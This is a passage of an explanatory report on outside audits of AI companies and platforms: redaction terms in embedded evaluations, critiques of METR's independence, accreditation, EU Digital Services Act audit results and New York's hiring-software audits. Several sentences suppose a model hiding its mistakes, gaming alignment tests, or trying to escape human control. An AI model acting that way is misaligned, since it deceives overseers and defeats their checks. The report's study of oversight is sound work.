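OpenAI is not allowed to make Apollo remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. This protection is important, but a company can still weaken a finding without changing its wording. For example, if Apollo wrote that training probably rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, OpenAI could redact as confidential the three training examples that support the claim. The conclusion would stay in the report, but readers could not judge it, and OpenAI could call it speculation.

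Evaluators can limit the damage from redactions by publishing a description of what was removed. For its November study, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

For that study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which looks much broader than the categories it announced in October. METR started the work in August, so older terms may have applied. Even the October categories could cover a lot. A fact about a model's architecture may be trivial, but it could also be the main reason to think the model can do reasoning that nobody can read.

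### Is METR a meaningful check on Anthropic?

The bluntest criticism came in September, before Anthropic had published its terms. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, for four main reasons.

Personal ties are one concern about auditors' independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed accountants' rules, under which having lived with or dated someone at the client would normally count as a conflict. Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public.

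Funding is another concern for auditors' independence. Besides the free tokens, Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges concedes there is no proof that anyone intended the money for METR.

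Gyges also argues that METR is far too small. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and Gyges doubts that more than a tiny fraction of them work directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR's website lists at least 25 technical staff, so Gyges may underestimate its capacity, but six people can still examine only a small part of what Anthropic does.

The last reason is Anthropic's power over METR. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Gyges replies that a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and METR's staff know this.

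METR addresses the first two points through its conflict-of-interest policy, which commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. Disclosure doesn't remove the bias. It lets readers discount a finding, but they can't easily tell by how much.

METR's published work is a better defence of its independence. METR has criticised Anthropic's staff survey, found it plausible that the company had crossed one of its own warning thresholds, and reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. An evaluator that only wanted to please its hosts would be unlikely to have published these findings. But there is no publicly known case of METR making a finding serious enough to halt a launch, so its record doesn't show what it would do with one.

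Anthropic's October terms partly meet these objections, since METR can publish without Anthropic's approval and complain publicly about redactions, but they don't address the last one. Bak-Coleman makes a related criticism of AEF-1, that it can't stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation. A contract could help by setting a minimum term, requiring public reasons for ending it early, and letting the evaluator finish its report on what it has already seen. A law could go further by taking the decision about access away from the company.

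METR is therefore a better check on Anthropic's mistakes than on deliberate deception.

### Access without evidence

An evaluator with a company laptop may read thousands of documents and still lack a test that could show the safety claim to be false. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar point about Anthropic's arrangement with METR, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

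An auditor can get evidence for claim B by matching every large payment in the retailer's bank ledger to an approval, which takes only a few days and two sets of records. Spending a month in the retailer's offices gives the auditor access, but not necessarily that evidence.

Frontier developers' claims are harder to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that companies don't make standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because training taught it to game them. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, since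 researchers can't develop safety standards by relying on evaluators' private judgements.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by developers and report the results publicly. It warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Outsiders can't easily check whether findings influence decisions, since a company could publish every criticism and launch the model anyway.

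### Who checks the auditors

Few customers can judge whether an auditor is competent, so in many industries another body does it for them. A version of this already exists for AI management-system certificates. A company that wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI, hires a certification body. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those bodies, including what their auditors need to know about AI. It builds on the general standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars them from offering consultancy on management systems. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, can assess whether a certification body meets these requirements.

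This system makes certificates more trustworthy, but they cover the retailer's procedures, not what its agent tells customers, so they have little to do with claim A. ISO/IEC 42006 also doesn't apply to METR or Apollo when they assess a frontier model, because they aren't certifying a management system.

Some researchers want accreditation to cover audits of AI systems themselves. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposed a national board to oversee AI auditors. A possible model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States and inspects some of their completed audits. An AI board could re-examine a few audits each year and withdraw accreditation from a firm that had missed an obvious problem.

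Cotra's doubts apply here too, since a board can't approve a method for measuring loss of control if nobody agrees on one. But it could start enforcing rules of conduct now, covering job offers, investments, disclosure of redactions and the keeping of test records, because these don't depend on settled science.

### Too few qualified auditors

The shortage of evaluators hardly mattered when companies gave outsiders little access, but it does now. If each of the 12 companies that had published safety frameworks by May 2025 took in a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 72 evaluators, about twice METR's entire staff. The open letter's condition of several evaluation teams at each company would multiply that number.

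METR is already part of both companies' arrangements, so a flaw in its methods could affect both. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Defence contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems for clients. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many current evaluations focus on performance and leave out important measures, such as how often a model introduces security flaws into software.

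The shortage also makes strict independence rules harder to apply. People who understand how frontier models are trained mostly learned it at frontier companies. Excluding anyone who has worked for a developer in the past four years would remove many of the best candidates, and companies can often offer the rest much more than a nonprofit pays. A more workable rule would let former employees advise on technical questions but bar them from deciding the verdict on their old employer, much as the heart associations do with their panels.

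The retailer's insurer can draw on a larger pool of auditors. An accountant and a software tester could check claim B together without experience of training a large model. Checking claim A requires clinicians who can grade the answers and people who are good at attacking chatbots. Only questions about the inside of the rented model would require the scarcer specialists, and answering those questions would also require the supplier's permission.

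## What legally required audits have found so far

METR and Apollo work inside AI companies by invitation, but laws in the European Union and New York City require other technology companies to hire outside auditors and publish the results. Although these laws mostly cover social media, online shops and hiring software, they have produced enough reports for researchers to judge how well compulsory audits work.

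### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube, Facebook and TikTok. The companies that run them must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors or to users' mental well-being. Every year, they must also pay an independent firm to audit whether they have met these and other duties. The European Commission supervises them and can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for a breach (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

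The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) sets the audit rules. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants offer. Their conclusion on each duty is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The platform must give them access to documents, staff, algorithms and test environments, and must not influence their methods. On paper, these rights are much stronger than those most evaluators of AI models have had.

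Even when the law requires an audit, the platform chooses its auditor. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that 19 services published their first reports in late 2024, and that three of the "Big Four" accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the audits.

### What the auditors concluded

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. In 2024, 72 per cent of conclusions about individual duties were positive, 17 per cent were positive with comments and 11 per cent were negative. In 2025, the figures were 79, 15 and 6 per cent. KPMG audits some of the audited platforms, so it has an interest in showing progress. The percentages also exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion.

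The overall opinions look much harsher. Of the 23 services in the 2025 round, 19 received a negative opinion, because failing a few of the dozens of duties can be enough. X received one without failing any duty, because the Commission had so many investigations open. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position, but their auditor gave no overall opinion. Readers therefore learn little from the overall opinion and have to look at the separate duties. The table covers five of them for 2025.

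| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly tell people who report content what was decided and how to challenge it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect the privacy, safety and security of minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |

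Auditors most often failed platforms on the duty to send notices promptly, which they could check against records. They seldom failed platforms on how they managed risks. The reports attribute this to the lack of a firm standard for judging risks, though platforms may also be better at managing risks than at sending notices.

### Criteria that the platforms supplied

Under the Commission's rules, each platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. If the platform meets its benchmarks but the auditor has reservations about them, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive with comments", so a platform with a lax benchmark can pass.

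For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) read most of the first-round reports and looked for the auditors' own interpretation of the law. EY's report on Facebook contained none. EY copied the text of each duty as the criterion and added Meta's definition where Meta had one. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Meta first suspended users after seven violations in a year, blocking them for 24 hours in the region concerned. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but EY did not assess whether it was strict enough.

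Holznagel argues that the rule on benchmarks covers only how to measure compliance, and that auditors must decide what a law means to assess compliance with it. The Commission's wording partly supports EY, so the regulator is partly to blame for this weakness. If the retailer's insurer copied the arrangement, the retailer would define "enough detail to act on" in claim A, and the auditor would check whether the retailer had followed its own definition.

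Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Checkbox* how much such a definition can matter. They compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three duties that depend on algorithms. One duty bars platforms from using a person's profile to target advertising at them when the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that they are under 18. Meta's auditors took this to mean the user's stated age, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. YouTube's auditors reported that the company sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figure or method.

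### Few tests of what users experience

The auditors mostly inspected documents, settings and samples of code. EY wrote that it inspected "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content. Holznagel contrasts this with an evaluation under an earlier German law on online hate speech, in which testers sent platforms many reports and watched what happened.

A little more testing might have changed some conclusions. The DSA entitles users to a feed that is not based on profiling, and campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting once a user had chosen it. EY could have checked this by testing the apps for a few days, but it did not mention the problem. Some audits also excluded the algorithms, which are the main source of risk in a service that consists largely of recommendations. EY stated in its YouTube report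 that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements.

Solarova and colleagues cite an experiment that shows what auditors can miss by relying on a platform's own explanations. TikTok tells users why it recommended a video, and one reason it gives is that they commented on similar videos. It gave this reason for 34 per cent of the videos shown to test accounts that had never commented on anything.

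The study also found that auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence reached harsher conclusions. KPMG said it could not establish that TikTok's recommendation controls had worked throughout the period, because it lacked evidence on all the changes to the system. TikTok got a worse result for this reason, while YouTube passed on the basis of claims that had no published statistics to support them. If this pattern is general, a platform does better with a less candid auditor. But the study covers only the public versions of four reports by two firms, and the confidential annexes may contain some of the missing figures.

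Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users with different ages and interests and record what the platform shows them. This method resembles the black-box testing of the support agent and would have the same limits.

### Investigations, and an auditor replaced

Auditors often gave no conclusion on the duties that mattered most. EY left 14 provisions out of its first Facebook audit, including those on minors and systemic risk, because the Commission was investigating the company and might have evidence EY had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte had recommended this approach. Albert suspects the firms feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds no legal basis for the omissions, and EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully.

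FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, reached conclusions on X's risk management duties even though an investigation was open, and it was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on those duties. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of its data risks but could not produce it. X also had a policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI objected that X had treated this policy only as a safeguard, when it might also create risks.

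X declined to follow the recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. For the second round it hired another firm, BDO, which belonged to the industry group and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The effect was the same as if X had shopped for a lenient auditor, because the second report had no negative findings on points where the first did. X may have had other reasons for the change, and some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors in AI audits.

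The two failures need different remedies. EY's reports were weak audits because EY tested little and accepted Meta's definitions. FTI's audit was better, but X could ignore it. By December 2025 the Commission had fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, but had not decided the case on systemic risk or formally responded to the auditors' practice of withholding conclusions.

### The 2026 round and ChatGPT

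*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the first documents from the third round on 1 December 2026, when the round was still incomplete. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected this argument and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The Commission had published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, so auditors now have a standard that platforms did not write. Even so, a company can receive the same negative finding twice and leave its service unchanged until the regulator acts.

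These audits will soon cover an AI chatbot. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, giving OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that these duties, including independent audits, apply to ChatGPT's search function. Much of what people ask a chatbot may fall outside that function, and supervisors have not yet decided where its limits are. If OpenAI follows the first round's timetable, its first audit report will appear around spring 2028.

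The DSA covers risks to users' mental well-being, so the audit could address something close to claim A. An auditor who follows the approach of the first-round reports would check whether OpenAI had assessed the risk of self-harm and documented its safeguards. The auditor would also have to attack the chatbot and sample real conversations to estimate how often it gives out a method of self-harm.

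### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion and strongly influences the decision. Employers that use such software must have it independently audited every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the software.

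The audit measures an *impact ratio* for race, gender and combinations of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

If the software selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators of employment discrimination have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply with the law even if it publishes a ratio of 0.4. The ratio also does not show whether the software picks good employees or treats disabled and older applicants fairly.

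*Null Compliance* (2024) covers the first months of the audit requirement. For the study, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 per cent).

These low figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such software at all, and others may have decided that their managers give the score too little weight for the law to apply. Two employers with identical software can reach different conclusions about whether the law applies, and an outsider can't check their reasoning. Some may have published a report where the students did not find it, or sent the notices by email. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because they could count the employers that complied but not the ones that did not.

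Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers also had a reason to keep bad results private. The researchers calculated that an employer could be fined at most $547,500 a year for not publishing, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Suppose that 100 employers commission audits, 40 get a ratio below 0.8, and 35 of those don't publish it. Readers would see 65 reports, and 60 of them (92 per cent) would show a ratio of at least 0.8, even though every auditor had calculated correctly.

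Most employers rent their software, as the retailer rents its model. The city can regulate employers but not a software company based elsewhere, so neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the software's training data or inner workings. An auditor can calculate the ratio from records of who was selected, but would need more access to explain why the ratio is high or low.

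### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces Local Law 144. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance.

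*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a summary by an IT company, reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. The department had received only two complaints about hiring software. The auditors also made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, and staff directed only three correctly.

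The department relied on complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them, let alone whether the employer should have had it audited. Receiving only two complaints is therefore almost no evidence that employers complied. The comparison of 1 problem with 17 is more informative because auditors repeated the department's review. Few AI regulators have had their own work tested this way. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has since promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

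New York's difficulties therefore come mostly from how the law was written and enforced, not from the auditors. The city council chose a narrow measure and let employers decide whether the law applied to them, and the department missed likely violations. Under the DSA, by contrast, nearly every company publishes its audit, and the main doubts are about the audits' contents.

### What the law requires of AI developers

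Lawmakers have asked less of AI developers than of large platforms. The table gives the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Outside auditor? | Outside testing? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, for ChatGPT's search function | Yes, every year | At the auditor's discretion, unless reasonable doubts remain | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses | No, the provider assesses itself | No | 2 December 2027 |
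| EU AI Act, biometric systems | Yes, unless the provider fully applies recognised standards | Possible during the outside assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | If the law on that product requires one | Depends on the product | 2 August 2028 |
| EU code of practice, models with systemic risk | No | Yes, with exceptions, for companies that sign | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
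| California's SB 53 | No | No, only disclosure | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No, only disclosure | 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling it. For most listed uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself by examining its own quality management and technical documents. Hiring software that needs an independent bias audit in New York therefore needs no outside auditor under the Act.

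Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the main exception. If the provider has not fully applied recognised European standards or specifications, it must go to a *notified body*, an outside organisation approved by a national authority. The notified body reviews the provider's quality system and documents, and can run its own tests if the provider's are not convincing. For AI in products such as medical devices, the provider follows the product's existing approval procedure, which often already involves a notified body.

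These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The EU's July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, so there are no results to examine yet.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, including by adversarial attack, but lets them use their own staff. A developer that signs the EU code of practice must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. The shortage of evaluators makes the second exception important. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, which would avoid a company choosing its own examiner.

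California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, including their approach to using third parties. When they release a new model, they must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who finds one may have found a breach of the law.

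New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and they must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A new state office will oversee them, but they do not have to hire an auditor.

**Federal proposals.** The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The government would run the tests without a private auditor. The VET AI Act, first introduced in 2024, would have the government's standards agency, NIST, write voluntary guidelines for outside assurance of AI systems. Federal action could weaken the state laws. In December 2025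 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers unlawful, and asked for a proposed national framework that would override many of them.

These laws probably don't require an outside audit of the retailer's support agent. The agent is too small for the DSA, is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, and is not a frontier model. The insurer will have to get its audit through a contract.

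### What the record shows about harmful behaviour

The DSA audits are good evidence that outside auditors will report breaches when a duty is specific and leaves a record. Claim B involves such a duty. The case of X is also a reason for the insurer to require the retailer to explain any change of auditor.

The audits provide much less evidence about claim A. Scott and Jahangir point out that the DSA documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. The rise in positive conclusions from 72 to 79 per cent could mean that platforms became safer, improved their paperwork or learned what auditors would accept. To find out, researchers would have to compare the conclusions with measured harm, such as how often a teenager's account receives videos about self-harm before and after an audit.

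A bias statistic would not show whether claim A is true either. If the support agent gave out self-harm methods in 1 in 50 conversations in both English and Spanish, its impact ratio between the two languages would be 1, which indicates no disparity.

It would be a mistake to conclude from these audits that auditors cannot test for harmful behaviour, because most of them barely tried.
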